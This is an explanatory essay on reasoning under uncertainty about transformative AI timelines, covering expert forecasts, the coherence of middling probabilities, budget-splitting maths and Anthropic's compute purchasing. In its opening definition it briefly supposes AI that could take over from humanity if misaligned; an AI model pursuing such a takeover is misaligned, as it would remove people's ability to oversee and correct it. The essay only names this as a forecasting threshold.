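# How to act when you are unsure whether AI will soon transform the world

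## What middling belief is, and why some call it incoherent

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilisation on a large scale. In *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 Forethought essay, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, gave three examples of the threshold: AI that could take over from humanity if it turned out to have the wrong aims, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the worldwide rate of technological progress. Ord set the threshold there because most plans need to pay off before that point, and events would probably disrupt any plan due to pay off later.

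A credence is how likely a person thinks something is, as a percentage. A timeline is a person's spread of probability over the years in which transformative AI might arrive. People often shorten a timeline to a single year, but the full spread gives a credence for any period. Ord's timeline gives roughly a 10% chance of transformative AI within three years, 20% within five, 50% by 2038 and 90% within a century.

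A middling credence here means a credence of roughly 10% to 70% that transformative AI arrives within the period a decision covers. On Ord's numbers, the same person would have a middling credence when taking out a ten-year loan but a low one when planning next summer's holiday. Many people with middling credences hear that such a belief is incoherent in practice, and that they should either stake everything on transformative AI or disregard it. If this all-or-nothing claim were right, many informed forecasters would hold incoherent beliefs.

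### How far apart informed forecasts are

Ord's essay also reports the forecasts of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* and a leading proponent of the view that transformative AI will arrive early, and of Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects it much later. Scott Alexander published another forecast in June 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. In August, three members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The update forecasts a narrower milestone, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Its dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

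| Forecaster | Event | Even chance by | Wider range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI able to take over if misaligned, and doubling the pace of science and technology | 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years | Forethought |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 80% interval: 2027 to after 2050 | Forethought |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | – | Forethought |
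| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 50% interval: 2027 to 2045 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Kokotajlo, August | Full automation of coding | November 2027 | 80% interval: January 2027 to April 2030 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Halstead, August | Full automation of coding | January 2029 | 80% interval: January 2027 to January 2050 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Lifland, August | Full automation of coding | January 2030 | 80% interval: June 2027 to October 2070 | Lifland and colleagues |

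A single date leaves out much of Kokotajlo's forecast for expert-level AI. His most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The forecast put 28% on the current American presidential term, 35% on the next, 13% on the one after and 24% on everything later. Ord complains that anyone who hears this as "four years" will take it to mean three to five.

Shared evidence does not seem to close the gaps. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead work together and use the same model, yet the dates by which each was 90% sure still fell 40 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), reports that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Definitions account for some of the remaining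 spread. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Ord concludes that nearly everyone should hold a broad timeline. One of his reasons is that equally well-informed people disagree, and a narrow forecast leaves almost no chance that one of them sees things more clearly. That argument weakens for anyone with good private evidence, such as staff who see unreleased models. He also points out that the individual forecasters are very unsure. This is true of most of them, though Kokotajlo's August range for automated coding spans little more than three years.

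### What changed in the autumn of 2026

AI systems settled several famous open problems in mathematics that autumn. Forecasts changed afterwards, though mainly for another reason. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff would likely arrive during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Kokotajlo's forecast in Ord's essay had put the chance of a comparable system arriving by January 2029 at 28%.

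The biggest single cause was a report from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration that large by November was below 4% even under their most aggressive model. They wrote in haste and warn of possible modelling errors, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Even so, the group had expected surprises in either direction, and this one was towards faster progress.

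Mathematical results are weaker evidence about transformation. In July, the podcast host Rob Wiblin had argued in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that AI companies can train models very effectively wherever a computer can check the answer, so he already assumed that AI would become superhuman at mathematics. He pays more attention to messy work, such as running a café at a profit. In the experiments he reviewed, AI managers still failed, but no longer catastrophically.

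The effect on the world is therefore the less certain part of the question. Alexander, who forecasts it separately, gives a 25% chance that less than three years will pass between AI that *could* do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that *does* half of them, and a 50% chance that it will be less than ten. Ord, whose median was still 2038 in July, made a similar point in Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). He suggested that a superintelligent system fresh from a data centre might resemble a brilliant new graduate and, depending on the job, might need between six months and 20 years to reach the level of a senior employee.

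Mainstream economic forecasts for the next two years do not predict a transformation. Large banks expect the American economy to grow by 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027, down from 2.6% in 2026, according to *华尔街集体预警* (2026), a December article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) that cites Bloomberg. Goldman Sachs's chief US economist does not expect AI's larger effects on employment before 2028. The Conference Board, a business research group, forecast world growth of 3.2% in both 2027 and 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Conference Board Sees Global Growth Rising to 3.2% in 2027* (2026). However, these are central estimates, which might look much the same whether the forecaster gave transformation a 1% chance or a 20% chance.

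A bet with a longer horizon is more informative. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) describes a bet on whether, in a single year by the end of 2033, American output per person will rise at least 15% above its previous peak. The economist Arnold Kling read the odds as four to one against. At those odds, the break-even probability is 20%, a middling credence about the economy itself rather than about what a model can do in a laboratory.

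### Three versions of the all-or-nothing claim

The all-or-nothing claim bundles together three complaints that need different answers.

One objection to middling belief is that it is confused. On this view, AI will either transform the world or it won't, and a person who says "30%" has failed to make up their mind. People imply this more readily than they argue for it. Ord describes a debate in which people join the short-timeline or long-timeline camp and gloat whenever the latest evidence favours their side. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz comes close to this view in *The Three AI Pills* (2026), where he allows "two valid choices", believing either that AI will become far more capable or that it will come to do approximately everything better than people. He does not reject probabilities, since he says he would put increasing weight on the more modest view if progress stalled for a sustained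 period. But his two choices leave out a reader who gives one of them a 40% chance.

Other critics accept that the belief makes sense but doubt that anyone really holds it. They argue that someone who did would bet, quit their job or sell everything. The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who fear an AI catastrophe whether they are shorting the market. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten challenged Alexander more specifically, arguing that anyone who sees a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2027 should accept a bet at three-to-one odds that employment in knowledge work will be collapsing by the end of that year. The bettor would win $3,000 if it was and lose $1,000 if it wasn't.

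The numbers in that offer do not work as the commenter intended. At a credence of 25%, the expected gain is 0.25 × $3,000 = $750 and the expected loss is 0.75 × $1,000 = $750, so even a sincere believer has no reason to accept. The offer also concerns the wrong event because, as other commenters replied, AI may be able to do a job before it actually does it. Multiplying Alexander's 25% for capable AI by 2027 by his 25% for a delay of under three years, and treating the two as independent, gives a chance of about 6% that AI does half of all knowledge work by 2030. At that credence, he would lose $750 on average by taking the bet. The general challenge still stands, because it is fair to wonder what a belief about the future of civilisation amounts to if it changes nothing that a person does.

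The remaining critics accept the belief and its sincerity but object to dividing resources. They argue that, whatever a person's credence, some option has the highest expected value (the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability), so every pound spent on anything else achieves less than it could. The economist Steven Landsburg has made this argument about charity, concluding that a small donor should give everything to the single best cause.

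Advice to work only on AI projects that produce results within a year or two follows the same reasoning, and Ord rejected it in the July interview. He said the risk that AI achieves the result first might cut the expected value of a five-year project by a fifth or even a half, but the project would still be far better than a short one if it would otherwise achieve ten times as much. His reply changes which option is best, but it does not by itself show that anyone should split their effort. That depends on whether the best option stays best as more money goes into it, and on whether the person choosing can survive being wrong.

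### Why a credence of 30% is coherent

The charge of confusion is the only one that can be answered without knowing anything about a particular decision, because probability theory defines incoherence exactly. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the definition in the 1920s and 1930s. A person's credences are incoherent if betting in line with them would mean accepting a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

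Suppose Ana is 30% confident that transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2035. A ticket that pays $100 if it does is worth $30 to her, and a ticket that pays $100 if it does not is worth $70. If she buys both, she spends $100 and gets $100 back either way, so nobody can exploit her by selling her the pair. Now suppose she is also 80% confident that transformative AI will not arrive by then. She will pay $30 for the first ticket and $80 for the second, collect $100, and lose $10 whether or not it arrives.

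Timelines can be incoherent in a less obvious way. Ben, answering on different days, says transformative AI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 30% chance of arriving by 2035. He will buy a ticket that pays $100 if it arrives by 2030 for $40, and sell somebody the same kind of ticket for 2035 for $30, which leaves him $10 down. If transformative AI arrives by 2030, the two payouts cancel, and if it arrives after 2035 or never, neither ticket pays, so he loses $10 either way. If it arrives between 2031 and 2035, he also owes $100 on the ticket he sold and loses $110 in total.

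Both mistakes lie in how the numbers fit together. Probabilities of 30% and 70% are just as coherent as 1% and 99%. Ana would not become more rational by rounding her 30% down to zero, because she would then be willing to sell, for a penny, a promise that might cost her $100.

The charge of confusion probably seems plausible partly because there is a real, related mistake, which is to treat a 30% credence in transformative AI as a belief in AI that is 30% transformative. Ana expects one of two very different worlds and does not know which. If she planned for a blend of the two, with somewhat faster growth and somewhat fewer jobs, she might be planning for a future she thinks unlikely.

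A more serious objection is that the estimates are unreliable. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from around 15%, and acknowledges that such guesses are unstable on reflection. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), then to November 2027 by August. Sarma and colleagues note that different ways of asking about the same milestone can shift survey answers by 10 to 15 years, which suggests that plenty of forecasters would do no better than Ben. This instability is a good reason to say "somewhere between 20% and 40%" instead of "30%", and to check one's answers against each other. It doesn't support 0% or 100%, which are much stronger claims based on the same unclear evidence.

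Bets are also an awkward way to measure belief that AI will soon transform the world, because money might lose its value in the world where the bet pays out. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten reckoned that $1,000 might by then be worth less than ten bottle caps. That is a problem for anyone who uses bets to test sincerity, but Ana's tickets only show whether her beliefs are consistent with each other, so it does not matter what the winnings could buy.

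### Two errors that uncertainty invites

A person can hold a coherent middling credence and still reason badly from it. Ord thinks two such mistakes are all too common in policy.

One mistake is to treat uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible timeline one likes. A minister who hears that experts find both next year and the 2040s credible may plan only for the 2040s. Ord compares this to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as usual because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. The mayor's credence is 20% but he acts as if it were zero, which is all-or-nothing behaviour with no argument behind it. In the interview, Ord added that if the volcano might erupt within a year, the town needs an evacuation plan, since there is no time to build anything. If it might hold off for ten years, the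 town should also start on earthworks to divert the lava. Preparing for only one of these dates leaves people exposed if the other proves right. Someone who finds 2028 credible and drops every project that would take longer makes the same mistake.

The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty is gone. Waiting makes sense when the answer will arrive before the deadline, and Ord thinks that here it very probably won't. By the time everyone agrees, only the bluntest responses will be left. The November forecast partly supports his view. New evidence led Lifland and colleagues to change their forecast substantially in under three months, but the new date was about a year away, which leaves little time to negotiate a treaty or build a new agency.

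Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments draw up contingency plans now in case transformative AI arrives early, and decide in advance which observations should make them reassess, such as AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Officials could then put off the costly steps until the evidence justified them.

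## When one large bet is right and when a partial one is

Whether to split a budget depends mainly on how much good an extra dollar does for work that already has a lot of funding. Suppose Carla, a philanthropist, has $100 million to give away. Early work, such as testing models that AI companies are about to release, helps if transformative AI arrives within ten years. Late work, such as training people who are still at school, helps if it takes longer. Carla thinks there is a 30% chance of early arrival and, to keep the sums simple, assumes that each kind of work is useless in the other case.

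Carla also thinks early work has three times the leverage of late work. Leverage is how much a unit of effort achieves if a given timeline turns out to be true. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering leverage alongside the probability of each timeline, but as its title implies, early work may not have the advantage she gives it.

### When every dollar does as much as the last

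Suppose first that returns are linear, so that twice the money does twice the good. If a dollar of late work does one unit of good in a late world, a dollar of early work does three in an early world. Averaged over both worlds, a dollar of Carla's does 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units of good if she spends it on early work and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 units if she spends it on late work. Spending everything on early work yields 90 million units on average, spending everything on late work yields 70 million, and an even split yields 80 million. Every dollar she moves from early to late work loses 0.2 units on average, so she should put all her money on early arrival even though she thinks it probably won't happen.

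This makes her decision very sensitive to small changes in p, her credence in early arrival. Early work wins when 3p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 25%, so moving from 24% to 26% shifts her whole budget to early work. Choosing wrongly near the threshold loses little, though so sharp a switch may look absurd to a forecaster whose numbers could easily be off by ten points. At 24%, early work yields 0.72 units per dollar and the alternative yields 0.76, so choosing early work loses about 5%.

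*Give to multiple charities?* makes a similar point about ordinary donations. The case for picking a single charity is only as strong as the gap between the best and the second best, so a donor who finds a close choice painful may as well give to both. At a credence of 30%, Carla would do 11% less good with an even split than with the better single bet. If early work had thirty times the leverage instead of three, she would do 46% less.

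### Landsburg's case for a single charity

The best-known argument for concentrating, which Landsburg made in *Giving your all* (1997), is that a donor should choose consistently. A donor who gives $100 to the aid agency CARE rather than to the American Cancer Society has judged that CARE will do more good with it. The donor's next $100 should also go to CARE, because the first gift left hunger about as large a problem as before. This holds even if the donor is unsure which charity is better, because the best guess about the first $100 is also the best guess about the second.

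Landsburg thinks people are right to spread their investments and their leisure. Buying a few technology shares largely solves the problem of owning too few of them, and two hours of golf meet much of the need for exercise. But no ordinary donor comes close to solving hunger. Landsburg also asks donors who plan to support CARE today and the cancer charity tomorrow what they would do if a stranger gave $100 to CARE first. Few would skip CARE and go straight to the cancer charity. But if CARE is still their top choice after a stranger gives it $100, it is hard to see why that should change after they give $100 themselves. Landsburg suspects that people who spread their donations are partly buying the satisfaction of having helped many causes.

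*The one charity theorem* gives a short proof. Let the total good be a function u of the sums x₁, x₂ and so on that a donor gives to each charity. If the function is smooth and the sums are small, a straight line approximates it well:

u(x₁, x₂, …) ≈ u(0) + s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + …

Here s₁ is the good that one more dollar does at the first charity, s₂ the good it does at the second, and so on. The donor does the most good by giving everything to the charity with the largest s, which leads to the advice "If you are small, pick one." The proof still holds when the donor is unsure of these numbers, because they can use the average of the plausible values for each.

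The theorem has two exceptions. The first is a threshold the donor can predict, as when two charities each need a small sum to reach a target. An unpredictable threshold doesn't count. For example, a donor to a crowdfunding campaign rarely knows what others will give, so each extra dollar only slightly raises the chance of reaching the target. The second exception is a gift that is large compared with the charity receiving it.

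Splitting ensures that some of Carla's money helps, whereas giving everything to early work leaves a 70% chance that she achieves nothing. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that this guarantee should carry no weight. On his view, people may reasonably be cautious with their own welfare, but they should maximise expected welfare when choosing between gambles that affect others. *Counterfactual Giving* gives an example of both attitudes. Its author would refuse a gamble with a 70% chance of doubling a decent retirement and a 30% chance of losing it, but would accept the same gamble with the effects of a lifetime's donations.

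Philosophers disagree about whether such attitudes are rational. But Landsburg's story about the stranger seems to me to favour Snowden, because people who need help gain nothing from knowing that some of it came from Carla.

For Carla, the weaker part of the argument is the assumption that the donor is small. According to *Counterfactual Giving*, Americans gave $557 billion to charity in 2023, when the median lawyer earned $145,760. A lawyer who gave away a whole year's salary would have raised the total by less than 0.00003%. Even at a single well-known organisation such as the Red Cross, the gift would have added less than a third of one percent. We can reasonably assume that doubling such a small gift doubles the good it does. But Carla's $100 million might be a large part of all the money in a young field, where the good a gift does may no longer be roughly proportional to its size.

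### When each further dollar achieves less

Suppose that Carla is the only funder of both kinds of work and that the good they do grows with the logarithm of spending. Every doubling then adds the same amount, so going from $10 million to $20 million does as much good as going from $20 million to $40 million. If x is the share she gives to early work and L is its leverage, the average good, apart from a constant, is:

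pL × ln(x) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − x)

Carla should keep moving money until the next dollar does equally well on either side, since otherwise she could gain by moving some more. With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the amount already spent, so the balance comes where:

pL / x = (1 − p) / (1 − x)

Solving for x gives:

x = pL / (pL + 1 − p) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%

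She gives about $56 million to early work and $44 million to late work, in proportion to 0.9 and 0.7. Under linear returns, she would give all the money to early work because it has the higher number.

Returns diminish less steeply if the good grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money does twice the good. The best shares are then proportional to the squares of the two numbers, so early work gets 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.49), or about 62%. The table below shows how Carla's choice would change with her credence if the leverage stayed at three.

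| Credence in early arrival | Early share, linear returns | Early share, square-root returns | Early share, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| 20% | 0% | 36% | 43% |
| 25% | any share | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 100% | 62% | 56% |
| 40% | 100% | 80% | 67% |
| 50% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| 70% | 100% | 98% | 88% |

Carla may not know which column applies to her. If returns follow a square root and she gives everything to early work, she does 21% less good than she could have. If returns are linear and she splits her money 62 to 38, she loses only 8%. With numbers as close as 0.9 and 0.7, splitting is the smaller mistake. That would change if one kind of work were ten times as good as the other.

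There is a decent theoretical reason to expect benefits to grow roughly with the logarithm of spending. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt imagines a field made up of many separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others, with about the same number at each order of magnitude of difficulty. If people solve the easy ones first and the hard ones are no more valuable, each doubling of the money spent buys about the same benefit.

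A logarithm fits the returns only roughly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's simulations, 100 problems are equally valuable and each is 5% harder than the one before. If returns were logarithmic, the next unit of spending would be worth a fifth as much after 1,000 units as after 200. In the simulation, it is worth about a quarter as much when people work on all the problems at once.

Cotton-Barratt warns that the rule can fail near the beginning or end of a field, or where one discovery matters far more than all the others. Both warnings might apply to work on transformative AI, which is a young field and might depend on a single treaty or technique. Returns can also increase with scale. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* reports a preliminary finding that university research shows increasing, constant or decreasing returns depending on the case, while national research and development tends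 to show increasing returns. If doubling the money quadrupled the good, an even split would do less than half as much good as giving everything to early work, so Carla would again make one large bet, but for a different reason.

Her 56% also depends on what she means by leverage. The formula assumes that early work does three times as much good at every level of spending. She might instead mean that a dollar of early work buys three times as much labour, with the same diminishing returns as any other labour. If returns are logarithmic, ln(3x) equals ln(3) + ln(x), so the three only adds a constant and doesn't change the best split. Early work would then get 30% of the money, exactly her credence. With square-root returns, it would get 62% under the first meaning and 36% under the second. Anyone who quotes a leverage figure should therefore explain which meaning they intend, although with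 linear returns both give the same split.

### Why a donor may specialise while the field spreads out

Carla will rarely be the only funder, and her best split usually depends on how much the whole field has already spent. Suppose that other donors have put $50 million into each kind of work and that returns are logarithmic. Carla's $100 million will bring the total to $200 million. Early work should get 56% of that, or $112.5 million, so she gives it $62.5 million and the rest to late work.

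Suppose instead that the others have put $500 million into each side. With Carla's $100 million, the field will have $1.1 billion, of which early work should get about $619 million. Carla can only bring early work up to $600 million, so she should give it all her money. She should split her money only if the others have spent less than about $350 million on each side. Landsburg's advice is therefore compatible with diminishing returns, because returns are close to linear for somebody who adds only a little to the field.

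Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* describes what happens when everybody follows this rule. Donors fund the best charity until it has no room for more money, then the next best, and so on. The donations end up spread across several charities even though each person gives to only one.

This works if donors can see what the others have done. If ten donors of Carla's size each saw that early and late work had $500 million apiece, and all gave to early work at once, early work would end up with $1.5 billion and late work with $500 million. The next dollar would then do more than twice as much good in late work as in early work. A donor who can't see what the others are doing may have to guess or ask them. Snowden concludes that the most persuasive reasons for splitting apply to large grant-making institutions rather than to typical individuals, which fits these figures.

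### Bets that leave nothing for the next bet

Carla will not go bankrupt by funding the wrong kind of work, but a company or an investor might. The risk of a loss so large that they cannot continue is a separate reason to make only a partial bet.

Dana has $100 and can make a bet that has a 70% chance of tripling her stake and a 30% chance of losing it. On average, the bet returns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 times the stake. If she bets five times, staking everything she has each time, her average result is about $4,080. But she has an 83% chance of ending with nothing, and the average comes entirely from the 17% chance that she wins all five bets and ends with $24,300.

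Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, studied the same difficulty through a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable wire. Staking everything on every tip maximises the gambler's average wealth, yet a gambler who went on doing so forever would be certain to go broke. Kelly's alternative was to maximise the rate at which wealth grows over a long series of bets, which means maximising the average of its logarithm. If Dana stakes a fraction f of her money, a win multiplies her wealth by 1 + 2f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. She should therefore choose f to maximise:

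0.7 × ln(1 + 2f) + 0.3 × ln(1 − f)

The answer is to bet 55% of her money each round. A win then multiplies her money by 2.1, and a loss leaves her with 45% of it. Over five rounds, the most likely result is four wins and one loss, which turns $100 into about $875. She has an 84% chance of finishing ahead and never reaches zero, but her average result is much lower, at about $1,065.

Staking too much does more damage than the average return suggests. If Dana regularly staked more than about 91% of her money, it would shrink over the long run even though every bet was in her favour. If she had overestimated her chances and the true probability of winning were 50%, the best stake would be 25%, and continuing to stake 55% would lose her roughly 3% a round in the long run. Someone unsure of their probability estimate therefore has good reason to stake less than the formula gives.

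Kelly also found that a gambler who can bet on every outcome, with a bookmaker who takes no cut, should divide all the money in proportion to the probabilities and ignore the odds. The same mathematics applies to the version of Carla's problem where leverage doesn't affect the answer and early work gets 30%.

Kelly's rule assumes that the gambler can reinvest the winnings. Kelly contrasts this with a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest average return every week, because a loss doesn't reduce the next week's dollar. Someone who donates out of a salary is in much the same position, so the risk of ruin isn't a reason for them to split their donations.

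The rule also assumes a long series of bets, but transformative AI can arrive only once. Kelly concedes that if the game stops after a set number of rounds, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. A household that values every doubling of its wealth equally would stake 55% on Dana's bet even if it could bet only once. A billionaire's heir could reasonably bet all their pocket money, because losing it would barely affect their wealth.

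### Paying a little now to decide later

Carla and Dana cannot change a decision once they make it. In other cases, a small step now makes a larger one possible later. Suppose a city thinks there is a 30% chance that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, and that being unprepared for it would cost $100 million. A full programme costs $40 million and would prevent the whole loss. A pilot costs $5 million and would let the city complete the programme for another $40 million if a warning came in time. Without the pilot, the city could not prepare after a warning.

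| Plan | AI arrives after a warning | AI arrives without one | AI does not arrive | Average cost if half of arrivals bring a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full programme | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Nothing | $100 million | $100 million | $0 | $30 million |
| Pilot | $45 million | $105 million | $5 million | $26 million |

If the city could only choose between the full programme and nothing, it should do nothing, because the programme costs $40 million and prevents an average loss of $30 million. The pilot changes this. If a warning is certain to come before AI does, the pilot costs 5 + 0.3 × 40 = $17 million on average. If the chance of a timely warning is w, the average cost in millions is:

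5 + 0.3 × (40w + 100(1 − w)) = 35 − 18w

This is below $30 million whenever w is greater than 5/18, or about 28%. At a 50% chance of warning, the pilot has the lowest average cost, even though it is not the cheapest plan in any single column of outcomes. A city council that couldn't agree on the probabilities might instead compare the plans by regret, which is how much worse each plan turns out than the best choice for the future that occurred.

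The pilot also works best at middling credences. If half of arrivals come with a warning, it is the cheapest plan for any credence between about 17% and 50%. The city should do nothing if its credence is below that range, and build the full programme straight away if it is above. If a warning is certain, the range widens to between 8% and 88%.

Economists have studied this kind of calculation since the 1970s, mostly for environmental decisions. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, traces the idea to work published in 1974 by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher and, separately, by Claude Henry. They showed that waiting can be valuable when the outcome is uncertain, the decision is irreversible and the decision-maker can learn something in the meantime.

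In the chapter's example, the owner of a forest can clear it for farming at any time but can never restore it. If the owner waits, they can learn how valuable the forest is. Keeping it yields 320 in total if it proves valuable and 60 if it proves less valuable, while clearing it later yields 140 in either case. An owner who waits can therefore keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it otherwise, but clearing it today removes that choice.

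Option value, the worth of being able to decide later, doesn't always favor delay. The OECD chapter notes that postponing action on climate change avoids irreversible spending but allows damage that may also be irreversible. The city faces a similar tradeoff, since it pays $105 million if AI arrives without warning. Toby Ord's view that the uncertainty very probably won't clear up in time is a reason to keep w low. But the pilot is worth funding even without certainty about timelines, provided there is a better than 28% chance that good enough evidence will arrive early enough for the city to spend the other $40 million.

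A false alarm would lead the city to complete a programme it doesn't need. If a warning comes before every real arrival, the pilot still beats doing nothing as long as false warnings occur in fewer than about 46% of the futures without AI. If a warning comes before only half of real arrivals, the limit falls to 14%. A city considering a pilot should therefore work out beforehand which signs would make it go ahead, and how often those signs might be wrong.

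How the city learns also affects whether a partial step is best. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) compares information that arrives with time, whatever a decision-maker does, with information that comes from acting. For example, a company looking for oil is more likely to find out whether there is any if it drills deeper. In the paper's model, benefits are linear and the decision-maker is indifferent to risk. When information only comes with time, the best choice is always to develop either all of a natural area now or none of it. When development itself produces information, the best choice is often to develop part of the area.

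The city's pilot could be useful in either way, but so far it has only kept the full programme possible while the city waits for outside news. If running it also showed which parts of the programme work, the city would have another reason to start small, and perhaps to make the pilot somewhat larger. A pilot that did neither would only make the city look prepared at low cost.

### When the money belongs to several people

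Carla has one credence and one set of values, but a foundation's board, a pension fund or a government may have several. Suppose two trustees, Erin and Farid, have equal votes over $100 million and agree that early work has three times the leverage of late work. Erin's credence in early arrival is 60% and Farid's is 10%. With linear returns, Erin wants to spend everything on early work, which she values at 1.8 units per dollar against 0.4 for late work. Farid wants to spend everything on late work, which he values at 0.9 against 0.3 for early work.

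They could average their credences to 35% and give everything to early work, which would give Erin all she wanted and Farid nothing. Or each trustee could direct half the money, in which case Erin would expect 110 million units of good from the whole budget and Farid 60 million. The reasons to split the money this way are fairness and the likelihood that a trustee who lost a coin toss for the whole budget would try to reopen the question next year. Expected value alone doesn't favour the split, since each trustee would expect the same amount of good from the coin toss.

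With square-root returns, Erin and Farid would both prefer the split to the coin toss, because each would expect about 41% more good from it. Trustees can also disagree about values rather than dates, so some foundations divide their money between moral outlooks, a practice called worldview diversification. None of this helps a single donor who has already settled on one credence and one set of values.

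### How much of the all-or-nothing claim survives

Putting everything into one option is often right when the contribution is small. Someone with $2,000 to give, or a spare day each week to volunteer, should usually choose one place for it, although people may have personal reasons to vary how they spend their time. At that scale, each extra dollar or hour does roughly as much good as the last, a failed donation doesn't put next year's at risk, and few people can learn much from a $200 pilot.

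Specialising is still different from acting as if one were sure. If Carla thought early work had twice the leverage of late work instead of three times, a small donor with the same 30% credence would do best to give everything to late work, which would yield 0.7 units per dollar against 0.6 for early work. The advice to specialise also applies only to money or time with linear returns. Each extra dollar of personal savings adds less comfort than the last, and losing all one's savings would be a disaster, so someone who gives every donation to early work can consistently keep paying into a pension.

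## An AI company deciding how much computing power to buy: Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, has to order computing power (or compute) one to two years before it knows how much its customers will use. It may lose customers to a competitor if it orders too little, or go bankrupt if it orders too much. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI will probably match the best human experts within a few years, yet he has deliberately bought less compute than that forecast seems to call for.

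### A plan to survive a bad year

In an on-stage interview in December 2025, recorded in DealBook Summit's *Anthropic Chief Executive Has A.I. Bubble ‘Concerns’*, Amodei described a "cone of uncertainty" around future demand. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to between $8 billion and $10 billion in 2025, according to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*. Amodei did not know whether 2026 would bring $20 billion or $50 billion, so he wanted to buy an amount of computing power that Anthropic could pay for even in a 10th percentile scenario, one worse than nine out of ten possible outcomes.

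This rule limits how much a company spends on compute, but it doesn't restrict the company to what it would need in a bad year. A company with good profit margins can pay for its compute if sales disappoint and still have enough to serve many more customers if sales go well. Amodei said that his margins basically determined how much buffer he had.

He also said that some competitors were "YOLOing" (from "you only live once"), and that a small timing error could hurt them even if the technology did everything they hoped. He refused to name anyone, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO sees a looming economic risk* and Sources both took him to mean OpenAI.

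### Patel's objection

Two months later, in the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why he did not buy far more computing power. Amodei said he was 90% confident that a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years, and had a hunch, closer to 50/50, that it would take only one to three. Patel replied that Nobel-level work is worth trillions of dollars, so anyone who expects to sell it that soon should want the biggest data centre they can get. He thought Anthropic's caution suited someone with more moderate timelines.

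Amodei answered that he was surer about the technology than about the revenue. Even if the models arrived on schedule, he said, trillions in revenue might take another year or two to follow, or conceivably five. Businesses take time to change how they work, and a new drug still needs trials, factories and approval.

Amodei then calculated that if Anthropic's revenue, about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026, grew tenfold twice, it would reach $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Anthropic could order $1 trillion of compute a year to match. But if the growth came one year late, revenue would be $100 billion and Anthropic would still owe $1 trillion for compute. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion. Amodei said that with an order that large, even $800 billion in revenue would leave the company bankrupt, and no hedge could prevent it. He chose to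 buy enough compute to support hundreds of billions in revenue and to accept that he might have to turn some customers away.

Patel objected that a real country of geniuses would not have to wait for slow customers, because it could start its own companies or do AI research. He said he would happily buy $5 trillion of compute to run one. Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year would bring much more than buying $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying the trillion. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but said it would not be enough to justify the risk of going bankrupt first.

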